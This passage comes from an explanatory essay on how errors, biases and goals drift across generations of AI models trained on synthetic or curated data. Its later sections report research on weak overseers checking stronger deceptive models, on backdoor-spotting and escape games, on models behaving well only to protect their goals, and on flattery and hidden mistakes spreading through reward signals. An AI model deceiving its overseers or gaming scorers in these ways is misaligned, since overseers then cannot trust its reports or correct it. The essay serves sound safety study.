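Larger synthetic sets slow the growth but don't stop it. Accumulation stops it, but the first error, E1, keeps its full size forever because no new real data arrives to reveal it. The lineage would do better not to retrain at all. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Learning from Synthetic Data* for the simpler problem of estimating a mean, where the same sum appears. Using only the first, real batch gives an error of 1, and giving every later batch equal weight raises it to 1.64.

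The language-model test used TinyStories, a set of short stories for small children written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new model from scratch in each generation and had it write a dataset as large as the original. They measured the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on original stories that the models had not trained on.

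| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, writing less varied text | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million weights | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The loss even fell slightly with accumulated data, perhaps because those models trained for more steps. But more steps alone can't explain the advantage over replacement, because GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 when it trained on a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The second row shows results at a lower sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model stick to its most probable words. Lowering the temperature did enormous damage when each generation replaced the data and almost none when the data accumulated.

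Accumulation worked less well for image generators trained on photographs of celebrities. Their error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement. The images still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories mostly disappeared. So the bound from linear regression may not hold for every kind of model, and an average score can hide the loss of less common features.

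### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand and colleagues studied a developer who keeps the same real data in every generation, adds output from the latest model, and continues training from the existing weights. They proved that this process is stable, with small errors shrinking in each generation, if the model can fit the real data closely, the first version starts near the best possible fit, and the share of real data is large enough.

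In the best case, where the model can fit the real data perfectly, the gain is at most

λ/(1 − λ),

where λ is the number of generated examples for each real one. With one generated example for every four real ones, the gain is at most a third. With two for every five, it is at most two-thirds. At one for every two, the limit reaches 1 and the proof no longer applies, so the guarantee requires that generated data make up less than a third of the total. A model that fits the real data poorly needs a larger share of real data.

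This condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues did not show that it is necessary. In their tests with an advanced image generator, training stayed stable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even with equal amounts of real and generated data. On a set of faces, it was stable only when there were more than twice as many real images as generated ones. Training on generated images alone failed in every case.

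Two papers from 2026 consider the more realistic case in which new human data keeps arriving. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, assume that each generation adds real data and output from the latest model to everything collected so far, and that nobody can tell the two apart. They prove that the model still approaches the true distribution if real data makes up any fixed share of each new batch. After n generations, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at most about

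1/n^min(p, r).

Here r is the share of real data, and p describes how fast the same learner improves on clean data. For many simple estimates p is 0.5, meaning that four times as much data halves the error. In that case, contamination doesn't change the rate if more than half of each batch is real. Halving the error limit takes 16 times as many generations at 25 percent real data, and 1,024 times as many at 10 percent.

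Amin and colleagues reach the same rates for estimating a mean, including the change at one-half, but with an exact formula instead of an upper limit. This agreement matters because a guarantee of eventual success can be almost useless in practice. A lineage with 10 percent real data would have to run from generation 10 to about generation 10,000 to halve its error.

Real models may need less human data than these rates suggest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds, carrying the weights forward each time. With no real data, its vocabulary shrank almost to nothing and its predictions got steadily worse. With 10 percent real data, it kept its variety and its predictions continued to improve. But they note that the standard training objective for language models doesn't directly meet the assumptions of their theorem, so the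 experiment supports the general conclusion more than the exact rates.

### When every generation adds the same error

These analyses treat error mainly as noise from limited data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* examines an error that would remain with unlimited data and perfect learning. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly before the end, which leaves a little noise in the image. The next model learns from these slightly noisy images and adds the same amount of noise again.

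Suppose fresh images make up a share r of each generation's data, and count one round of blur as one unit. The average amount of blur follows

blur(n+1) = (1 − r)·blur(n) + 1,

which settles at 1/r. With half the data fresh, the average image has gone through two rounds of blur, and with 10 percent fresh, ten rounds. The distribution settles down, but at a point away from the real data. Fine detail suffers most, while broad features survive better. The paper proves that developers can eliminate the compounding by stopping closer and closer to the end in successive generations.

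The equation has the same form as the earlier recursion for error, and it describes the effect of fresh human data more generally. When a share r of the data is fresh, the gain falls from 1 to 1 − r. The push, b, remains, so the error settles at b/r. With a push of 0.01 and a tenth of the data fresh, that level is 0.10. Halving the push lowers it as much as doubling the share of human data.

### Why researchers disagree about collapse

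Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from different assumptions about the real data, and their results can all be correct. Shumailov and colleagues' theorem assumes that each generation gets none of it, and the error grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the original set remains but never grows, and the error levels off. Wang and colleagues assume a steady supply of new data, and the error goes to zero.

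Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it means that the error rises without limit. A model that has permanently stopped generating glasses and accessories may not have collapsed in this sense, but it has if collapse means losing rare events. This difference also affects how researchers interpret experiments. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from a test on images of faces that keeping the real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed the error levelling off.

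Two results on fresh human data conflict because they cover different kinds of learner. Amin and colleagues prove that when more than half the new data is synthetic, a standard classifier, which gives one answer in each case, can stop improving even though correct human labels keep arriving. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner that reproduces the proportions in its data will improve with any share of real data.

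Suppose the first model always gets a question wrong, and in each later generation 40 percent of the training answers to that question come from people, who answer correctly, and 60 percent come from the previous model. A learner that reproduces the proportions in its training data will answer wrongly 60 percent of the time in the next generation, then 36 percent, then 22 percent. A learner that always gives the most common answer will stay wrong in every generation, because the wrong answer always has a majority. Amin and colleagues found other learning methods that succeed with any amount of synthetic data, although they ignored how much computation these methods would take.

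### When feedback amplifies a bias

The same distinction helps determine whether a bias in human data grows. Suppose 70 percent of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, and a model has to label new photographs in which the cook's sex is unclear. If it samples labels in the proportions it has learned, it labels 70 percent of the new cooks as women, and adding these labels to the training data leaves the proportion unchanged. If it always picks the more likely label, it labels all of the new cooks as women. When half of the next training set comes from people and half from this model, the proportion rises to 85 percent. With a tenth from people, it rises to 97 percent.

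In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied systems whose outputs become training data for later models. They found that a bias was more stable when a model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data. They tested this on image classification, on identifying who is doing what in a picture, and on text generation.

Bias can stay within limits even if models don't match their data exactly. Suppose each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most one percentage point, and people supply a share r of the data. The total exaggeration is then at most 1/r points, which is 2 if people supply half the data and 10 if they supply a tenth. There is no useful limit for a model that exaggerates heavily, like the one that labels every cook as a woman.

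Fresh human data preserves whatever bias people already have. Wang and colleagues prove that if the human data has a fixed bias, the lineage converges to the biased distribution as fast as it would have converged to the true one without the bias. More of the same data brings the model closer to the biased distribution. For example, if users consistently give high ratings to answers that flatter them, a steady supply of new ratings would keep the lineage producing flattery.

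Wang and colleagues also show that if the bias in the new human data shrinks towards zero, the model still approaches the true distribution, even if its earliest training data was badly biased. How fast it improves is then limited by the slowest of three things: the learner itself, the share of human data, or the correction of the bias.

### When people absorb the models' opinions

All of these results treat people as a fixed source of data. But people read what models write, and some of it changes their opinions, so new human data may partly reflect earlier models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that people now write articles, software and blog posts over several rounds of work with AI, and such text is neither purely human nor purely synthetic.

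In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and later learn from users whose beliefs they have reinforced. Over time, this loop could reduce the variety of opinion and lock in false beliefs. They tested the idea with language model simulations and records of real conversations with GPT models. In the conversations, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released. These drops fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for the cause, because a new version can also attract different users or change what people use the model for.

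A small extension of the recursion illustrates why this loop matters. Let m(n) be the model's distance from the original target and h(n) the distance of people's average opinion. In each generation, people move a fraction c of the way towards the model, and the model learns from a mixture in which people supply a share r:

h(n+1) = h(n) + c·(m(n) − h(n))

m(n+1) = r·h(n) + (1 − r)·m(n) + b

Suppose people supply 10 percent of the data and each generation adds a push of 0.01. If models never influence people (c = 0), the model settles 0.10 from the target, as before. If people move 5 percent of the way towards the model in each generation, neither settles. After 100 generations, people have moved 0.31 and the model has moved 0.38.

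The gap between them stabilises at 0.067, smaller than the gap of 0.10 when people keep their own opinions. A developer who compared each model with current human opinion would therefore see better agreement in the lineage that is drifting without limit. The developer could detect the drift only by comparing the models with the original target, or with opinions recorded before the models came into use.

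People also learn from direct experience, older books and one another. Suppose these influences pull average opinion back by 5 percent of its distance from the starting point in each generation. The model then settles 0.20 from the target and people settle 0.10 from it. So human data can stop the drift, but only if something outside the loop limits how far people's opinions move. Text that people wrote before language models became common is one such influence, although it gets older and doesn't cover new questions.

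Some movement of this kind may be an improvement. A model that persuades people of something true also changes human opinion, and an anchor to older opinions would slow that change. The equations measure distance from a starting point, not whether the starting point was right.

### Why stable data does not guarantee stable goals

A lineage can reproduce human data faithfully and still have the wrong goals. Human writing includes lies, flattery and bad advice, and a model that matched it perfectly would produce them as often as people do. That is why developers train the model further after pretraining. But most of the responses in that later training may come from other models, as they did for Olmo 3, so a lineage pretrained on plenty of human text can still get little human data at this stage.

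A model can also have a serious fault that barely changes its average prediction loss. If a fault makes the right token ten times less probable at one position in every 1,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0023. Replacing the data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test raised it by more than 0.5 in four generations. A change too small to look like a drop in quality could still determine whether a model reports its own mistakes.

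A model's goals can also drift without a drop in quality. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that model collapse always makes a model perform worse, whereas subliminal learning can pass on a trait without any loss of performance. None of the collapse experiments planted a trait and then varied the share of human data to see whether the trait faded faster. If a trait behaved like the errors in the simple recursion, 10 percent fresh data would reduce its gain by a tenth, but only if that data was relevant to the trait. Ordinary articles might do little to correct a model's willingness to hide a mistake.

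Collapse could still affect goals through the loss of rare examples. Generated datasets tend to lose uncommon cases first, and cases where a model should refuse a request, admit uncertainty or ask for permission may make up a small part of its training data. Human data would help if it contained enough of these cases. But people have written few examples of some of the most important ones, such as an AI system helping to design its successor, and there is no established human practice for a model to learn from.

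## Does selecting the best outputs correct errors or add new ones?

Curation, like adding fresh human data, is a way to keep a lineage near its target. People, programs or other models choose which outputs enter the next training set. Olmo 3's developers, for example, filtered the reasoning that other models had written for its training. Selection can remove errors that would otherwise pass to the next model, but the people or programs that select also have biases, which affect the selection again in every generation.

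### Repeated reweighting

Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways, A or B, each half the time. A scorer slightly prefers A, which makes an A answer 10 percent more likely than a B answer to enter the next training set. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, the odds of A (its share divided by B's share) follow

odds(n+1) = 1.1 × odds(n).

After ten rounds the odds are 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, so the balance has moved from 50:50 to about 72:28. With more than two possible outputs, the rule is

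new probability = old probability × weight / average weight,

where the weight is proportional to the output's chance of selection.

If A is the better answer, this corrects an error. But the effect of a fault in the scorer grows in the same way. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and the scorer favours the flattering one by 2 percent. Or suppose one answer in 1,000 hides a mistake, and the scorer favours such answers by 10 percent because they look cleaner.

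| Rounds | Better answer, favoured by 10% | Flattering answer, favoured by 2% | Answer that hides a mistake, favoured by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 72% | 55% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 11% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 88% | 93% |

The scorer adds the same amount to the log-odds of hidden mistakes every round, so its effect is a push. While the mistakes are rare, it looks like a gain of 1.1, because their share grows by almost 10 percent a round. If developers corrected the scorer, the share would stop growing but would not fall.

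Selection multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, so it can't produce an answer that the model never gives. It also can't correct a fault that the scorer doesn't detect. If faulty and sound answers get equal scores, selection doesn't change the ratio between them.

### Where curated loops end up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed image generators that learn from the pictures users choose. Midjourney, for example, shows four images for a prompt, and a dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones that users asked to enlarge. In the team's model, each image x has a score r(x), and a user who sees K images picks x with probability

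exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r) over the K images).

They proved that the average of exp(r) then rises in every round by at least

(1 − 1/K) × (variance of exp(r)) / (highest value of exp(r)).

The guaranteed improvement is largest while the outputs differ widely in score, and it ends when they all have the highest score. The remaining outputs keep the same proportions to one another as in the first model.

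Offering users fewer options slows the process. In the example with two answers, the balance after ten rounds is 72:28 if users choose from a very large number of outputs, but only 62:38 if they choose between random pairs. With a very large number, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the original model, so the equivalent penalty after ten rounds is a tenth of what it is after one.

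The proof assumes that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly, that users' preferences never change, and that the first model sometimes produces outputs close to the best possible score. Under these assumptions, later models produce more of what users pick, which may not be what developers want.

The team's experiments show how a bias can enter. They used CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes, and an image classifier in place of users. Selecting the images that looked most like airplanes turned the generator into an airplane generator within ten rounds. The team then selected the images that the classifier was most confident about, whatever their class. The classes became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

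When real photographs made up two-thirds of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score rose for a while before levelling off. Real data limits the effect of both good and bad scorers. In the example with two answers, suppose a tenth of the data comes from people who give each answer half the time. A's share then settles at 68 percent instead of approaching 100. If half the data comes from people, A's share settles at 52 percent.

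Real data may not be enough if someone deliberately corrupts the selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), Wei and Zhang found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from such an attack.

### A verifier with slightly wrong beliefs

Many developers use a pass-or-fail check instead of ranking outputs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with linear regression. In each round, the current model generates data, a verifier rejects any point too far from its own prediction, and the next model is fitted to the rest. Because the remaining points cluster around the verifier's predictions, the new estimate lies closer to the verifier's.

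Without a verifier, each model inherits its predecessor's error in full, as in the work on model collapse. With one, the distance between the model and the verifier shrinks. If it shrinks by a constant factor ρ, and noise is left aside, the model's error is

e(n) = v + ρⁿ·(e(0) − v),

where v is the verifier's own error. Suppose v is 0.3, ρ is 0.8, and the model starts with an error of 1 in the opposite direction, so e(0) is −1. The error is −0.13 after five rounds and only 0.03 after seven. It then rises to 0.16 after ten and 0.29 after twenty. A developer who saw seven rounds of improvement and carried on would end up with ten times the error. If both errors had been in the same direction, the model would have improved and then levelled off at 0.3.

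Filtering also produces early gains by reducing the random error that comes from having little original data. A stricter verifier brings the model to the same end point faster, so making the verifier stricter does not correct bias.

The theorem covers a verifier whose beliefs never change and whose range of acceptable values includes the true one. Real data enters only at the start, and exact convergence requires the number of accepted examples to grow without limit.

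Yi and colleagues mostly saw this pattern in their experiments. In a 60-round regression with a biased verifier, the estimate moved to the verifier's value instead of the true one. They also trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image error, the best version scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the strongest verifier was trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or got worse.

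The last experiment ran for 15 rounds on news summaries. Selection improved the summaries until progress stopped, while retraining without selection brought no clear gain. The verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, so every round added human information. A developer without such references would have to rely on a less accurate check.

### An owner and a public with different preferences

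*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models how two groups influence what an AI system learns. A company selects outputs for training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. Over time, this selected material outweighs the original data.

If the owner and the public share some or all of their favourites, only the outputs that both rate highest survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them.

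The owner's advantage in the last case depends on the team's equations, in which the next model copies the owner's selection exactly and the public chooses only afterwards. If both selections carried over in full, their weights would multiply and the order wouldn't matter. Suppose the owner gives outputs A, B and C weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.15, and the public gives them 1.0, 1.2 and 1.15. The combined weights are 1.20, 1.20 and 1.32, so C ends up with the highest weight although it is neither side's first choice.

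Falahati and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different favourites, no repeated selection process of this kind can do all of the following:

- keep the favourites of both sides in the long run
- give both sides equal influence
- reach the same result from any starting point

Two outputs, A and B, are enough to show the conflict between the owner and the public. If the owner multiplies the odds of A by 1.1 in each round and the public multiplies the odds of B by 1.1, their equal influence cancels out and the mixture stays wherever it began. If the owner's factor is even slightly larger, A eventually displaces B. Something else, such as a steady supply of outside data, would have to pull the mixture back for it to reach the same balance from any starting point.

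The team's test with GPT-2 is less clear than its theory. The owner and the public preferred sentences of different lengths, and when their preferred ranges did not overlap, the model's sentences settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The result fits the theorem only if the second range is correct.

The theory also treats preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks.

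### Models that train on one another's outputs

More selection by people can make a model worse by those people's own standards. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators on data that included each other's pictures. Instead of users, they used colour rules that preferred warm colours for the first model and cool colours for the second. Each training set had 8,000 images, half real and half curated.

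The researchers then gave the first model 2,000 more curated images per round, which raised the curated share from 50 to 60 percent. This improved its score for warm colours when at most 30 percent of its generated data came from the second model. In a setting with a larger share, it lowered the score. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither produced many images that its users would like, and extra curation made little difference.

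Part of the explanation is simple, because some of the added images came from a model that selection had pushed towards the opposite preference. But Zhang and colleagues show that curated data can also backfire when it initially pushes a model in the right direction. Suppose extra curation makes a model's summaries 1 point clearer and 1 point less accurate in each round. A second model rewrites the summaries as training data and passes back 80 percent of any loss in accuracy, which also makes the next summaries less clear:

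accuracy(n+1) = 0.8·accuracy(n) − 1

clarity(n+1) = 0.8·accuracy(n) + 1

Clarity starts at zero, rises to 1 after the first round, then falls to 0.2 after the second and −0.44 after the third, and eventually settles at −3. A one-round test would have shown that curation made the summaries clearer.

The paper's worked example, with a text model and an image model, is less convincing. With the numbers it uses, an error grows by a factor of about 1.6 on each pass through the loop, so the two models would never settle at the point where the paper calculates the effect. The paper does prove that two such models settle if real data makes up enough of both training sets.

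Curation can also fail to improve a model at its intended task. In another test, the team trained two language models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, each using only material from the other's domain. Each model got better at handling the other's kind of text, but its score on its own task hardly changed.

### Retraining the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model selects the outputs. Training a language model against a fixed reward model almost always raises its reward score. People's satisfaction with the outputs rises at first but then often falls, because the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) describes this pattern, called overoptimisation.

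Developers can respond by collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this. The language model had 410 million weights and the main reward model had 70 million. In place of people, a model with 7 billion weights labelled the preferences and gave the "true" score.

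Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. After one round, a language model that had moved far from its starting point had a negative true score, but by the fourth round, models that had moved equally far scored above zero. The new labels covered the answers that the old reward model had scored wrongly, so retraining corrected the mistakes the language model had been exploiting. For most methods, the gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

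The best results came from keeping the preference data from every round and restarting the language model each time. Merging the successive reward models worked less well, although larger reward models narrowed the difference. Carrying the language model's weights forward was the least reliable choice. The model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, so a better reward model had less to select from. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped, but still worked less well than restarting.

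The same 7-billion-weight model both labelled the preferences and measured success, so this experiment can't show what a bias in human judgments would do. A reward model would presumably learn that bias more accurately each time it was retrained.

### Models that grade their own answers

Some developers have removed the separate reward model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B score its own responses and then trained it on the resulting preferences. They tried this because a fixed judge trained on human preferences may limit how far a model can improve. Over three rounds, the model became better at following instructions and judging responses. The final version ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

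The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading. Its developers thought a judge that stopped improving would give less useful feedback and be easier to exploit. They also had to counter a preference for long answers.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a model grades its own answers, scoring each by the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. If training follows that score fully, with a penalty strength of 1, each round squares the odds, so the process corrects errors only where the model already favours the right answer. A model that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time would rise to 69 percent, then 84, then 96. One that starts at 45 percent would fall to 40, then 31, then 17. Squaring the odds doubles their logarithm, whereas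 a fixed scorer adds a constant amount to it each round.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested whether self-grading amplifies errors in practice. They used safety questions and had GPT-5 judge both the models' answers and the models' grades. They defined fidelity as the share of grades that agreed with GPT-5. To vary fidelity, they reversed some of Llama 3.1 8B's correct grades.

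| Fidelity at the start | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no grades reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| About 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Bad grades do harm even without a feedback loop, so the team isolated the loop's effect by repeating the runs with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The first round was the same in both versions. Over the next two rounds, fidelity fell from 72.1 percent by another 12.8 points when the model graded itself, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Almost all of this further drop therefore came from changes in the judge. When a model grades itself, the same weights produce the answers and the grades, so learning from a wrong grade can make later grades worse.

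A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse even when nobody tampered with its grades. Its fidelity started at 71.8 percent, and its answer quality fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent in three rounds. The other three models improved or stayed stable. The fidelity below which a model gets worse varies with the model and the task, so 80 percent is not a general safety limit.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the decline by weakening the part of each update that would change the model's grading. The small model then finished at 84.4 percent, still below where it started. Developers would need a reliable judge outside the loop to find out in advance whether a model's grades are accurate enough, but self-grading is most attractive when they don't have one.

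## Can drift be noticed and repaired as systems become more capable?

A judge outside the loop helps only if it can recognise the fault, and this may get harder with each generation. In the earlier repair calculation, every failed lineage had the same chance of recovery. In practice, recovery depends on someone noticing the fault and then finding a fix that works. If overseers notice a fifth of all faults and a quarter of their fixes succeed, the chance of repair is 0.05. If they notice only one fault in fifty and their fixes succeed at the same rate, it drops to 0.005.

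Drift may become harder to notice as systems become more capable. Hubinger thinks people can still check present models by reading what they did, and can tell whether a fix has worked in the same way. A smarter system may do things too complex for people to follow, with faults too subtle to catch. Training may also stop correcting the system's goals. If a model behaves well only to protect its goals, it gets the same reward whatever those goals are, so they can stay wrong or drift further.

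The overseer may also share the fault, especially if it comes from the same lineage. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* warns that models will pass their blind spots to the models they help build. An instruction to check work carefully could become an instruction to make work look carefully checked. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 have already found that the model failed to flag glaring problems, yet identified them at once when asked. In the same article, Greenblatt blames reinforcement learning, which penalises a model for pointing out flaws in its own work.

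But each generation also provides a more capable auditor. The chance of noticing a fault therefore depends on how much less capable the auditor is than the system it checks, and on how much easier it is to check work than to do it.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model can learn more from a weaker supervisor than the supervisor knows. They had a small model label examples and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the result with the larger model's ceiling, meaning its performance after training on correct labels:

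share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its own ceiling. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between the two. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as strong as they were, but almost nothing when it was much weaker. They usually recovered about 10 percent when predicting which ChatGPT response people would prefer. This task is the closest of the three to alignment, because developers use such predictions as the reward in later training.

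Over several generations, the share that students fail to recover acts like the gain in the recursion for error. Let a model's shortfall be the distance between its performance and its ceiling, and suppose the ceiling rises by c in each generation. If students recover a share p of the gap, then

shortfall(n+1) = (1 − p)·(shortfall(n) + c),

which settles at c·(1 − p)/p. If the ceiling rises by 1 point per generation, the shortfall settles at 1 point when students recover half of the gap, and at 9 points when they recover a tenth. Even poor supervision can therefore keep a lineage within a fixed distance of its ceiling. But if students recover less as the gap widens, as they did in chess, the shortfall could keep growing.

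Burns and colleagues also tried replacing one large jump in model size with several small ones. They trained models of intermediate size, each of which labelled examples for the next. This clearly helped in chess, helped only slightly on the language tasks, and did not help with predicting preferences.

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. The team reduced the copying by rewarding students for confidence in their own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. This raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The method works when the student knows better than the supervisor, but it could protect a fault in the student when the supervisor is right.

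In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a longer chain on chess puzzles, from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to one with 14 billion, with each student becoming the next teacher. In some runs, a small network took the teacher's activations at the end of each answer as input and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The next student was then trained only on the answers with the highest estimates.

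| How the largest model learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Through the chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| Directly from the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| Through the chain, with filter | 48.2% |
| From correct answers | 40.0% |

The smallest model solved only 6.9 percent of the puzzles itself. The chain added little without the filter, but with it the final model did better than one trained on an equal number of correct answers, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected.

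The filter had learned from puzzles with known answers, so the chain still depended on correct information from outside. The filter also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer using this method to filter out bad goals would need examples in which the bad goals were already known.

An overseer may not have to supply correct answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weak model's criticism can improve a stronger model's work, even if it only suggests a general direction for revision. But someone still has to confirm that the revised work is better, and the weak critic may be unable to.

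### Chains of overseers

None of these students was trying to fool its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger model that is trying to fool it. It uses four games, in which the overseer has to find a secret enemy in a group conversation, judge a debate, spot a backdoor (deliberately hidden harmful behaviour) in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario.

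The team measured capability with Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 points above the first overseer would succeed about half the time in the debate game, where a judge who guessed would also be right half the time, and about one time in ten in the other games. The estimated rates fell further for stronger systems.

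These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the checker for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the rates multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 60 percent of the time. Using more steps makes each one easier, because the gap between the two models is smaller, but it also adds chances to fail.

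Whether more steps help depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose that overseers and their opponents benefit equally from greater capability, and that an overseer has an advantage of a points over an equally capable opponent. For a total gap of D points and n equal steps, Engels and colleagues' equations give

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

The table shows the results for a gap of 800 points.

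| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 | Advantage of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 23% | 85% |

A few steps help a great deal if the overseer has an advantage. Without one, extra steps do harm, because the overseer loses at least half the time, however small the gap between it and the system it oversees.

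The advantage may also change from one generation to the next. In the debate game, judges improved with general capability while debaters did not. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from capability than overseers did, but mostly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Overseers found the working ones no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for a whole chain. In a real chain, one step may affect the next, for example if a misaligned model passes its check and then approves a successor with the same fault. The calculation counts any such lineage as lost, which leaves out the possibility of later repair. The models were also deceptive only because they were prompted to be, so the results may be poor evidence about a model with its own reasons to deceive.

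### Automated alignment researchers

When overseers notice a fault, AI agents can now do much of the work of finding a fix. The most direct test is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten faults in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

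The agents never saw the test questions, and the team hid another benchmark from them completely. The table, based on Chen and colleagues' figures, shows the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the best method closed.

| Fault | Distance closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
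| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that the source doesn't support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The leading methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to larger models. The smallest gain was for sycophancy, which user ratings might reinforce again in every generation.

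For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't see how their ideas scored, so they couldn't use the scores to revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

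The team chose these faults partly because benchmarks can score them. On tasks that are hard to judge, an agent's mistakes could get past the people checking its work. Here a benchmark decides whether a fix succeeded, which the team considers comparatively safe.

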